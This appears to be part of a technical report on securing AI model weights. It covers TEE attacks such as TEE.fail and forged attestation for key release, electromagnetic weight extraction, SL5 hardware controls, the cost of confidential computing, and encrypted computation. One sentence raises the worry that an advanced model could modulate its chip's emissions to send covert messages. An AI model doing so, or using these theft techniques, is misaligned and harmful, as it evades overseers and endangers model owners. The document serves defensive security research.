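Researchers at KU Leuven and in Britain developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer to reach protected memory. According to KU Leuven, the interposer manipulates signals so that two addresses lead to the same physical location, which defeats the processor's access checks. The same team published an attack called BadRAM in 2024, using equipment that SecurityWeek says cost $10. Intel and AMD blocked BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM gets around them.

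In the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, the attacker only observes the memory traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
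| Server memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Brief access to the motherboard | Under 45 minutes with the server | Access to the server and control of its operating system |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Data from protected memory | A key for signing SGX attestation reports | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

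The TEE.fail attack takes three minutes according to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Either way, it could be done during a maintenance visit. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, but this is not much of an obstacle, because a TEE is supposed to protect its contents even from someone who has that control.

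### How predictable encryption exposed the keys

Listening to encrypted traffic should reveal very little. It revealed keys because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If $K$ is the memory encryption key, $a$ the physical address and $P$ the data, the memory holds

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

and nothing in the formula changes over time. The same data at the same address always looks the same from outside. An eavesdropper can therefore build a dictionary that links encrypted values to known data, and look up later values in it without ever breaking the cipher.

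Chuang and colleagues used this on the program that signs with Intel's attestation key. To make an ECDSA signature, the program works through the secret random number $k$ a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches one entry from a table it has just calculated. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry and then saw which ones the processor fetched, which gave them $k$. Rearranging the signature equation from the HSM example gives the private key:

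$$d = r^{-1}(s\,k - z) \bmod n$$

One signature was enough. The machine was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust status.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, encrypted the same data differently on each write and detected data that had been tampered with or replaced with an older copy, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. When Intel moved SGX to servers and raised the limit to a terabyte, it gave up these protections. Chuang and colleagues say that combining them with large memories needs more research. Anyone who wants to encrypt a terabyte of weights in HBM will face the same trade-off, and HBM is much faster than the memory in those servers.

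A dictionary attack probably wouldn't reveal many weights directly. The cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and the attack works when those bytes have only a few likely values, such as the entries of a known table, but sixteen 8-bit weights have up to $2^{128}$ possible values. The interposers also have to plug into a memory slot, and HBM sits inside the accelerator's package and has no slot. But a thief who has an attestation key may not need to read the weights from memory.

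### From a stolen processor key to a stolen model

Attested key release depends on the processor's signature. A thief with a stolen attestation key can forge a signed report that describes the approved loader program but contains the thief's own public key. The signature and measurements will pass the key service's checks, so the service will encrypt the data key with that public key. If the thief also has the encrypted weights, for example from the owner's cloud storage, they can decrypt them on any computer.

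The WireTap team demonstrated the central step on Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers share a secret called the consensus seed and should give it only to genuine TEEs. According to the Ritual employee's essay, the team joined a test version of the network with a forged attestation and received the seed.

If an attacker can forge the processor's report, a key service gains only limited protection by also requiring a report from the GPU. Nvidia's design relies on software in the processor's TEE to check the GPU and confirm its connection to the processor, so after a forgery nothing reliable ties the GPU's report to the machine that presents it. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one a front end for a language model, with no TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. They did not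 break into a GPU or extract a model's weights, but a user who relied on the attestation would have sent secrets to an unprotected machine.

The thief doesn't have to attack a machine that belongs to the model's owner. They can buy a server of the right type, extract its key at home, and use the key to impersonate a server in the owner's data centre. Guards at the data centre can't prevent this. An HSM's built-in identity key sits behind the mesh, so a thief would have to defeat the mesh to extract it.

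### The chipmakers' reply and the state of repairs

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings, but both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD therefore plans no mitigations. Keysight (2025) observes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Excluding them is a defensible engineering choice for guarded data centers, but it fits badly with the common description of confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider.

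Existing processors will stay vulnerable. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) still called it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

The proposed fixes instead prove where a machine is. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique ID of each processor it manages. A key service first checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the processor's ID matches a certificate from an organisation it trusts. A stolen attestation key doesn't help an attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to its original processor's ID. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The organisation can revoke a processor's certificate when it sells the machine.

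AMD already offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, and Intel has a scheme that lets owners endorse their machines. The Ritual employee wrote that Intel had not yet shipped the tools for this, but Sakurai describes them as part of Intel's attestation software. These schemes matter because ordinary attestation may not show which building a machine is in. The essay points out that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines, run it in a basement, and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

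A model owner with its own servers can list their processor IDs in the key policy. A thief then has to reach one of those machines, which guards are there to prevent. Sakurai's design relies on the guards succeeding and does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. A reviewer should ask whether the key policy accepts any genuine processor or only listed ones.

### What leaks through the air

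A chip also gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the data it is processing. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used these signals to recover weights from GPUs in two experiments.

For the close-range experiment, they held a probe over the bare chip of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras. It was running an image-recognition network with two layers. When a new result overwrites an old one in the chip's registers, the energy used depends roughly on how many bits change. For each of the 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight, the researchers predicted

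$$P = \sum_i \mathrm{HD}(s_i, s_i')$$

where $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the old and new contents of a register, and HD counts the bits that differ. The correct guess gives predictions that match the recordings best. Counting all the registers that depend on the same weight made the match much clearer than in earlier work, which had needed millions of recordings. Horvath and colleagues typically needed 100,000 to 300,000, and only about 10,000 in one case where they combined several signals.

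The attackers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer by setting most of the network's inputs to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight. This doesn't work on a language model, because the user can choose only the tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers.

The long-range experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The antenna stood a metre away, behind glass. The researchers assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in the three matrices they tested. They could also tell from the signals how many tokens the model had generated. Horvath and colleagues call this a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit.

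The study recovered one layer of a tiny network at close range, and narrowed down a few individual weights of a small language model at a distance. Recovering a large model would be far harder. Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding a weight whose neighbours are unknown could take up to $2^{44}$ guesses. A model with a trillion such weights would need up to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ guesses, each compared with thousands of measurements. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training the example model on 20 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. For now, training a model would therefore take less computation than recovering one this way. Better methods could shrink the search considerably, though, and a thief has far less to recover when a company has fine-tuned an open model by adding a small set of private weights.

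Metal shielding would stop the long-range leak, according to Horvath and colleagues. Shielding is harder against someone who can put a probe on the chip, but that person has to remove the heatsink and keep the chip from overheating. Shuffling the order of calculations or mixing in random values would make close-range recordings less useful.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires tamper protection everywhere confidential data is readable, not just HSM-style protection of the part of the chip that stores its keys. It leaves the mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment and says only that the response to tampering may include zeroisation. A buyer would have to work out a design before putting this requirement into a contract.

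Protection has to start before the chip is made, because someone who can alter it during manufacturing can build in a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. The draft therefore recommends that chipmakers use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacturing and integration. It also recommends approved lists of manufacturers to keep out counterfeit parts. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

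The draft's tests on a sample of delivered accelerators can find a fault that every chip shares but can easily miss a few altered chips. If an attacker has modified 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 and the buyer tests 100, the chance of testing at least one modified accelerator is just under 10%. Even then, the modified chip might pass, because a well-made backdoor doesn't affect normal functions. The draft therefore adds physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Periodic inspection could find an interposer that is still in place, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

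The draft's 100-decibel shielding for racks has to work between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, a range that includes the 2.6-gigahertz signal that Horvath and colleagues picked up. In open air, a loss of 100 decibels weakens a signal as much as moving the antenna from one metre away to 100 kilometres away. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might vary its chip's emissions to send messages. They haven't decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

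### Whether guards can replace the case

Guards can substitute for a tamper-proof case against most outside attackers. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. A criminal is unlikely to get through all that with an interposer. Guards can't stop an attacker who stays outside and uses a key stolen from another machine, so the owner has to block that attack by naming approved processors in the key policy.

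Guards offer less protection against people who are allowed in. KU Leuven cites maintenance staff as an example of people who could carry out Battering RAM. Two-person rules and escorts help, because an attack would then require both people to cooperate or one to be careless. The essay argues that such attacks are "loud", because someone has to bring in the equipment, install it on a live system and collect the data, and several people will probably know. So even if an attack leaves no trace on the server, there may be witnesses. That risk is a reasonable deterrent for a company, but less of one for an intelligence service that has spent years placing its own people.

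Guards offer no protection against the organisation that employs them. A cloud operator can allow its own technicians to tamper with the hardware, and a government may be able to order it to. The essay cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and says the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. An order to install an interposer would go much further than a demand for records, but an owner who fears such an order needs hardware that resists attack by its operator. The same applies to a sealed model on a customer's premises or on loan to another country, where the guards work for the customer or the borrower.

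An HSM's case also protects the device in transit and after theft, when nobody is guarding it. Accelerators mostly lack that protection, so the owner has to keep readable weights off them until they are inside the guarded building and erase the weights before the accelerators leave.

Neither guards nor tamper protection alone is likely to be enough against the attacker that SL5 describes, who has a billion dollars and years to prepare. Guards can't see a backdoor added at the factory, and a mesh can only slow down a well-equipped laboratory that has unlimited time with the machine. The two are much stronger together, because guards limit how long anyone has with the hardware and tamper protection makes an attack take longer. Owners of today's accelerators have only the guards, and the published attacks take minutes.

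## Measuring the cost in speed and money

Even imperfect protection may be worth having if the expense and loss of speed are small enough. The main drawback of running a protected server now on sale is lower speed.

### A fair comparison

The basic test runs the same model on the same machine under the same load, once with protection off and once with it on. If the server produces $T_{\text{off}}$ tokens a second without protection and $T_{\text{on}}$ with it, the loss is

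$$L = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{on}}}{T_{\text{off}}}$$

Asad and Grunseid changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the TDX protection around the virtual machine. They rebooted between runs because an earlier job can leave a protected GPU in a bad state. One early test without these controls showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so they repeated their main measurement five times with each setting, in two separate sessions.

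The tester has to choose between throughput and latency. Throughput is the number of tokens per second across all users, and it determines how many accelerators the owner needs. Latency is how long one user waits. If each token takes 50% longer, throughput falls by a third, so the two percentages aren't interchangeable.

The measured slowdown also depends on the load. Yin and Wang sent GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, roughly 1.2 requests a second, and throughput fell by only 1.1%. At that rate the server had enough idle time to absorb the delays. An owner would need to test at full load to learn how many more accelerators to buy.

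### Fast arithmetic and slow serving on the B300

Yin and Wang found that protection barely slows a B300's arithmetic. The GPU multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. When they submitted 96,000 multiplications as one job, the job took 7.04 seconds with protection and 7.03 without.

When models were served with the software package vLLM at its default settings, throughput fell by 13% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. It fell by 25% and 28% for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

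To find the cause, Yin and Wang profiled a test of the 27-billion-parameter model in which the loss was 26%. They traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost to 1,138 small copies from the processor to the GPU, which took an average of 32 microseconds each without protection and 1,389 with it. vLLM made six of these copies, each carrying a little bookkeeping data, for every step of text generation.

One of vLLM's default settings made things worse. It prepares the next step while the results of the last one are still on their way back to the processor, which normally saves time. In confidential mode the copies have to queue, so trying to overlap them only adds work. Yin and Wang measured both settings:

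| | Overlap on (default) | Overlap off |
|---|---|---|
| Protection off | 4,522 tokens/s | 4,153 tokens/s |
| Protection on | 3,550 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Comparing the best result in each row shows a 9% loss from protection, and this is the figure an owner should use. Comparing the results with overlap off in both cases shows only a 1% loss, but this understates the loss because nobody would run an unprotected server on its slower setting.

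Yin and Wang then wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, the patch raised the protected server's speed from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without protection. That closed about half the gap. Yin and Wang describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's speed as a share of the unprotected speed. They had the B300 for a limited time and did not repeat this test on it.

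### Loading the model

Weights have to be copied from the processor to the GPU at startup, which is slow in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 11 gigabytes a second through one secure channel, compared with 55 without protection. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, whose files total 59 GiB.

Sending pieces of the model through eight channels at once cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds. Opening the channels takes about five seconds and closing them about four, so the fastest version opened them in advance and closed them afterwards in the background. Both loading times come from protected runs, so the 34-fold difference shows how badly the default loader suits confidential mode, not how much protection slows loading.

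At the same speeds, the one-terabyte example model would take about 75 minutes to load with the default loader and just over two minutes with the improved one. A server that loads several GPUs in parallel could be faster.

### Small losses on the B200

Asad and Grunseid got both much worse and much better results on B200s. With an unmodified version of SGLang, another serving package, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost 34 to 39% of its throughput. They then applied patches that, among other things, move the wait for each token off the main thread, much as Yin and Wang's patch does. With the patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost a median of 1.2% and at most 6.5% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

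They traced much of the single-GPU cost to launching kernels, the GPU's small programs. A launch took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. If generating one token for each user takes time $t$ without protection, and involves $n$ launches that each take $\delta$ longer with protection, then

$$L = \frac{n\delta}{t + n\delta}$$

In one of their vLLM tests, $t$ was 4.5 milliseconds and $n$ was about 185, so the launches added about 2.3 milliseconds, for a loss of 34%. More users give the GPU more work in each step. If this raised $t$ to 20 milliseconds, the same launches would cause a loss of only 10%. A GPU twice as fast would halve $t$ and raise the loss to about 50%. This fits Yin and Wang's finding that the same workload lost about 10% on the slower RTX PRO 6000 but 26% on the B300.

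Recording the launches as one graph avoids most of this slowdown. In Asad and Grunseid's simplified test model, protection with separate launches made each step 2.4 times as long, but with a single graph it made each step only 4% longer.

Models that span several GPUs slow down further because the GPUs encrypt the data they send one another. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption cut bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. On eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, lost only about 3% of its speed when answers were 2,048 tokens long, but about 14% when they were 256 tokens long. Encryption slows reading the prompt more than generating the answer, because reading requires large exchanges between GPUs that hold up the work. When the answer is short, reading the prompt takes up a larger share of the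 total time.

Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model also reduces the loss. On four B200s, MiniMax lost 1.5% and still produced 94% as many tokens as it did on eight.

### Why the results differ

Most of the difference between 13–27% and 1–3% comes from software. Yin and Wang's higher figures are for vLLM's default settings, while Asad and Grunseid's lower figures are for patched software that groups its launches. With stock software, Asad and Grunseid's results were worse than Yin and Wang's, and Yin and Wang's fixes reduced the loss to 8 or 9%.

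A third study, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), supports this explanation. Verma and Drean compared several serving packages on Blackwell GPUs. Confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by as little as 1% with software adapted to it. With stock vLLM, the delay rose by about 30% under heavy load and more than doubled when there were few users.

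The teams disagree about which crossings between processor and GPU matter most. Yin and Wang attribute the loss they profiled to small copies and rule out launches. Asad and Grunseid blame launches, and Verma and Drean also found launches three to four times slower on a B300. The tests used different models and software versions, so both explanations could be right for their own systems, and the remedy in either case is to cross less often.

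Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports speed losses of 1.0 to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s. The unprotected baseline ran without an SGLang memory option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so the loss against a fully tuned server may be larger. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8% for a small Llama model on the older H100.

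| Study | Hardware and software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | B300, stock vLLM, busy server | 13–28% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM with overlap off | 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, stock SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | About 3%, or 14% for short answers |
| Nvidia | B300s, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
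| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | 4–8% |

Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells hosting on protected GPUs, as Phala's *Confidential LLMs* describes. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil. Both companies sell confidential computing. Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich, a university, but had support from Intel. Sellers have a reason to prefer low cost figures, so the high losses they report with stock software are probably more trustworthy than their best results. A buyer should repeat the test with its own model and traffic.

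The loss could be much larger for traffic between servers, which neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid measured. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with the network card, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a speed of 3 gigabytes a second for protected H100 servers, compared with 40 for unprotected ones. At those speeds, ten gigabytes of working data would take 3.3 seconds to move instead of a quarter of a second. The example model can avoid this delay because it fits in one server with eight B200s, but an operator who reads prompts on one group of servers and writes answers on another has to move data between them.

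Newer hardware should reduce the overhead of crossings. A standard called TDISP would remove the need to pass data through the bounce buffer, but Asad and Grunseid say their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

### What a fleet would pay

A fleet of $N$ accelerators that loses a share $L$ of its throughput has to grow to $N/(1-L)$ to keep the same output. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so 10,000 of them cost about $300 million, not including servers, buildings and power.

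| | 2% loss | 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accelerators needed | 204 | 3,333 |
| Cost to buy them | $6.1 million | $100 million |
| Cost to rent them for a year, per $1 of hourly price | $1.8 million | $29 million |

The last row assumes the owner rents each accelerator around the clock. At $3 an hour, for example, the annual cost would be about $5.4 million or $88 million.

The cost of a 2% loss is small next to the value of a leading model. At 25%, the extra hardware costs more than the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, and the owner may not be able to get 3,333 more accelerators at any price. Software that cuts the loss from 25% to 2% would save most of that money, and even 20 engineers at $500,000 a year each would cost only $10 million a year. A small company with 50 accelerators would save less than half a million dollars on hardware from the same improvement, so it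 would do better to wait for the patches to reach standard packages.

### Costs that the percentages leave out

The low speed losses depend on patched software. Nvidia advertises confidential computing as needing no code changes, which may be true of getting a model to run. Asad and Grunseid built and tested some of the changes needed for low losses because the standard packages didn't include them. Someone has to maintain such patches, repeat the speed tests after each update, and review the new code before the key service accepts it.

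**Repair.** A protected server that crashes has to restart, pass attestation and reload its weights before it can answer requests. With a slow loader, recovery could take over an hour for the example model. Faults can also be harder to find without the usual profiling tools. Yin and Wang couldn't complete their eight-GPU test because the program that manages the GPU connections was using outdated information. In their tests, when NVLink was off, the GPUs fell back to a path that carried about 10 megabytes a second, compared with 510 gigabytes a second over NVLink. A server with that fault might still respond, but too slowly to be useful.

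On Blackwell, confidential mode blocks multicast, which lets the switches between GPUs add up results for them. Protection also makes some other ways of saving time less effective. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, raised the overhead of protection on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. Operators also save GPU memory by moving the working data from earlier conversations to the processor's memory and fetching it back when needed. In Yin and Wang's test, protection raised the wait for the first token after such a fetch from 405 to 935 milliseconds, though switching off overlap brought it back to 413.

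Confidential mode limits the owner's choice of chips. It rules out cheaper GPUs such as the A100, and Chrapek and colleagues found that it also prevents dividing one H100 among several small jobs. elsiejang1 reports that Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. If an unsupported chip could run a model for 10% less, giving it up would cost the owner more than a 2% loss in speed would.

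### Computing on encrypted weights

Cryptography offers a way to use weights without ever decrypting them, so the owner doesn't have to trust the chip at all. With homomorphic encryption, a computer does arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers. For a function $f$ and an input $x$,

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Eval}(f, \mathrm{Enc}(x))\big) = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small error in the type of scheme that most language-model work uses. The computer that evaluates $f$ never has the decryption key.

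Multi-party computation divides each secret between computers that different parties control. One computer might hold $x_1$ and another $x_2$, where $x_1 + x_2 = x$ and neither part reveals anything about $x$. To add two secrets, each computer simply adds its own parts. Multiplication takes more work. The computers start with shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal only $\alpha = x - a$ and $\beta = y - b$, which look random, and then use

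$$xy = c + \alpha b + \beta a + \alpha\beta$$

Each computer can work out its own share of the result, but the computers have to exchange messages for every layer of multiplications, and a language model has many layers.

Both methods are still extremely slow. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed homomorphic encryption for language models in *SoK* and found it roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. Researchers have used it on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but only a fifth of the systems surveyed ran a standard model unmodified while keeping the whole prompt encrypted.

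*Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token with homomorphic encryption. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) reports 33 seconds on eight GPUs, but encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt. For multi-party computation, *From Models to Services* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for a system called PUMA. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about eight minutes for BumbleBee, which combines the two methods. The same paper cites under 7% overhead for TEEs.

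| System | Model | Time per token | Time for a 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 33 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.61 minutes | 13 hours |
| PUMA | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes | 42 hours |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | About 8 minutes | 67 hours |

Much of this research also leaves the weights exposed. In the usual arrangement, which *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adopts, the user's question is encrypted but the server holds the model in readable form, so a thief who breaks into the server gets the weights. *FAME* (2025) describes an arrangement that would protect them, in which a company uploads an encrypted model to someone else's cloud and the questions are encrypted too. But *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer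 Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than the other basic operations. Sealing weights this way could therefore be even slower than the published figures suggest.

Someone also has to decrypt the answers. If the same key decrypts both answers and weights, the owner could keep it in an HSM. But an intruder could then submit a piece of the encrypted weights as if it were an answer, and the HSM would decrypt it. Clulow found this flaw in PKCS#11. To prevent the attack, the HSM would need a way to distinguish answers from weights.

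The advantage of these methods over TEEs is that an interposer or a stolen attestation key wouldn't reveal the weights, because the machine never holds them in readable form. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026) compared five families of protection on performance, usefulness and fit with the threats they face, and found that none did well on all three. Even the TEE designs did not address the side channels they are most exposed to.

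For a large model, though, the difference in speed settles the choice for now. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, the fleet of 10,000 accelerators would produce about as much text as one unprotected accelerator.

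## Sealing weights during training

An HSM can generate a key itself from random bytes, and the key's history attributes then give the owner evidence that no copy exists elsewhere.

A model's weights also start as random numbers, but worthless ones. They become valuable over weeks of training on thousands of accelerators. For hardware to vouch for weights as an HSM vouches for a key, it would have to sign a record of each stretch of the training run. With $h_i$ for the hash of the weights after stretch $i$, $D_i$ for the hash of the training data and $M_i$ for the measurement of the software, one record could be

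$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}(h_{i-1},\, D_i,\, M_i,\, h_i)$$

A reviewer could then follow the chain from the random initial weights to the finished model. An unbroken chain would show that approved software on genuine hardware produced the weights. It would also show that the weights never left the hardware, but only if none of that software could send them out. This is hard to arrange because training constantly moves weights around.

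### One training step

Suppose a developer trains the one-trillion-parameter example model on 20 trillion tokens. In a training test without protection, Asad and Grunseid measured about 575 trillion operations a second on each B200. At that speed, about 2,000 B200s would finish the training in 60 days. The developer might spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs and train 16 copies in parallel. If the copies together process 16 million tokens per step, each step takes about four seconds and the run takes 1.25 million steps.

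Each step goes roughly like this:

1. Each copy of the model reads its share of the text and predicts every next token.
2. Each copy works backwards from its errors to compute a gradient, which has one number per parameter and shows how changing that parameter would change the error.
3. The GPUs average the gradients of all 16 copies over the network.
4. A program called the optimiser uses the average to adjust the weights.
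5. If the GPUs have divided the adjusting between them, they send one another the new weights so that the copies match again.

Most optimisers also remember earlier steps. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for the gradient $g$ and $v$ for its square. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it computes

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

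where $w$ is the weight and the Greek letters are settings that the developer chooses.

These formulas make gradients a partial substitute for weights. Someone who has an old copy of the weights and the optimiser's averages, and who records every later gradient, can repeat the updates to get the current model. They may not need the old copy, because the starting weights come from a random seed that developers often keep in an ordinary settings file. But at two bytes per parameter, one step's gradient is 2 terabytes, and the whole run produces 2.5 million terabytes. A thief who could record that much traffic could far more easily take the weights themselves.

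| Where | What a thief would find there | Usefulness to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 full copies of the model, each spread over 16 servers | High, but the thief has to collect and join the pieces |
| Network between servers | Gradients and, in many set-ups, new weights at every step | High where new weights cross it |
| Checkpoint storage | The full weights and the optimiser's averages, neatly filed | Highest |
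| Evaluation servers | A full copy for testing, often under another team's control | High |
| Researchers' dashboards | Summary numbers, such as the average error | Normally low |

Even the data sent to dashboards needs a limit, because an intruder who controlled the logging program could replace some of the logged numbers with weights. A tool that logs 10,000 four-byte numbers per step sends out 50 gigabytes over the run, half the size of a copy of the model compressed tenfold.

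### The size of a checkpoint

A checkpoint has to hold everything that training needs to resume, so its size depends on how many bytes the developer uses for each parameter. A common choice is 16-bit numbers for the fast arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for anything that builds up over many steps. For a trillion parameters, that gives:

| Item | Assumed bytes per parameter | Size | In the checkpoint? |
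|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB | No, the 32-bit weights can replace them |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 TB | No |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 8 TB | Yes |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB | 12 TB |

Some developers store the averages in fewer bits, which makes the checkpoint smaller. The checkpoint's large size gives little protection against theft, because a thief who wants to run the model can ignore the averages and round the weights to 8 bits or fewer, which leaves at most one terabyte of the 12 to steal.

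Checkpoints also accumulate. A developer who saves one every hour for 60 days and deletes none will have 1,440 of them, taking up 17,000 terabytes. A checkpoint saved a day before training ends has had 98% of the training, so it is probably almost as good as the finished model.

The Foundation for American Innovation notes that checkpoints allow long runs to recover from failures, but are also portable copies of the model. It compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train leading models, and found that the standards do too little to protect checkpoints. For now, it advises treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. It also warns that traffic inside a training cluster may be too heavy for the usual monitoring tools, and that stopping a run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.

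A developer can encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the protected hardware. In PKCS#11 terms, the weights are then sensitive but extractable, and their safety depends on the key that encrypts them.

### Why inference is easier to seal

Running a finished model (inference) never changes the weights, so the hardware can load them once and block every path out. If a server fails, the operator loads the same encrypted file onto another one. The developer can freeze the code between releases. Each token of a reply needs only about 17 bits.

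Training hardware needs a way to export the weights, because without one a single failure could destroy weeks of work. Developers also change the code during a run, for example when the error suddenly jumps or a new version runs faster, and each change needs new approval. GPUs also fail and have to be replaced. If a GPU lasts five years on average, a cluster of 2,000 loses about one a day, and each replacement has to pass attestation before it receives any weights.

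Size is another difficulty. The example model fits in one server for inference, but its 16 terabytes of training state would fill the memory of 88 B200s, or 11 servers, even without any working data. A TEE on Blackwell covers at most eight GPUs, so the developer has to join many TEEs.

### The measured cost on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid timed training steps for two of their company's own models on one server with eight B200s, with and without protection.

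| Model | Step without protection | Step with protection | Extra time | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 12% |
| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 10% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 19% |

The paper's general figure of 10 to 13% leaves out the 8-bit result. That result may not be typical. The 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, although 8-bit arithmetic should be faster, so the software was probably not well tuned for it. Still, a developer who trains in 8 bits should allow for more than 13%.

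Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. In the 41-billion-parameter model, the GPUs share the work of each layer and must add up their results before continuing. In the mixture-of-experts model, they send each token's data to whichever GPU holds the parameters that token needs. The arithmetic and the GPU memory ran at full speed. Most of the slowdown in serving came from software that developers can patch, but Asad and Grunseid consider the training slowdown the smallest the hardware allows.

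An 11% increase would add six or seven days to the 60-day run. If all of the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4 scaled with running time, the same increase would have cost about $9 million. A company that can spend $78 million on a model could afford this, though in a close race the lost week might matter more than the money.

### More than one server

No published test appears to show how much protection slows a large training run. Traffic between protected servers has to take a longer route through their processors. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted path between processor and GPU carried only about 10 gigabytes a second, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU.

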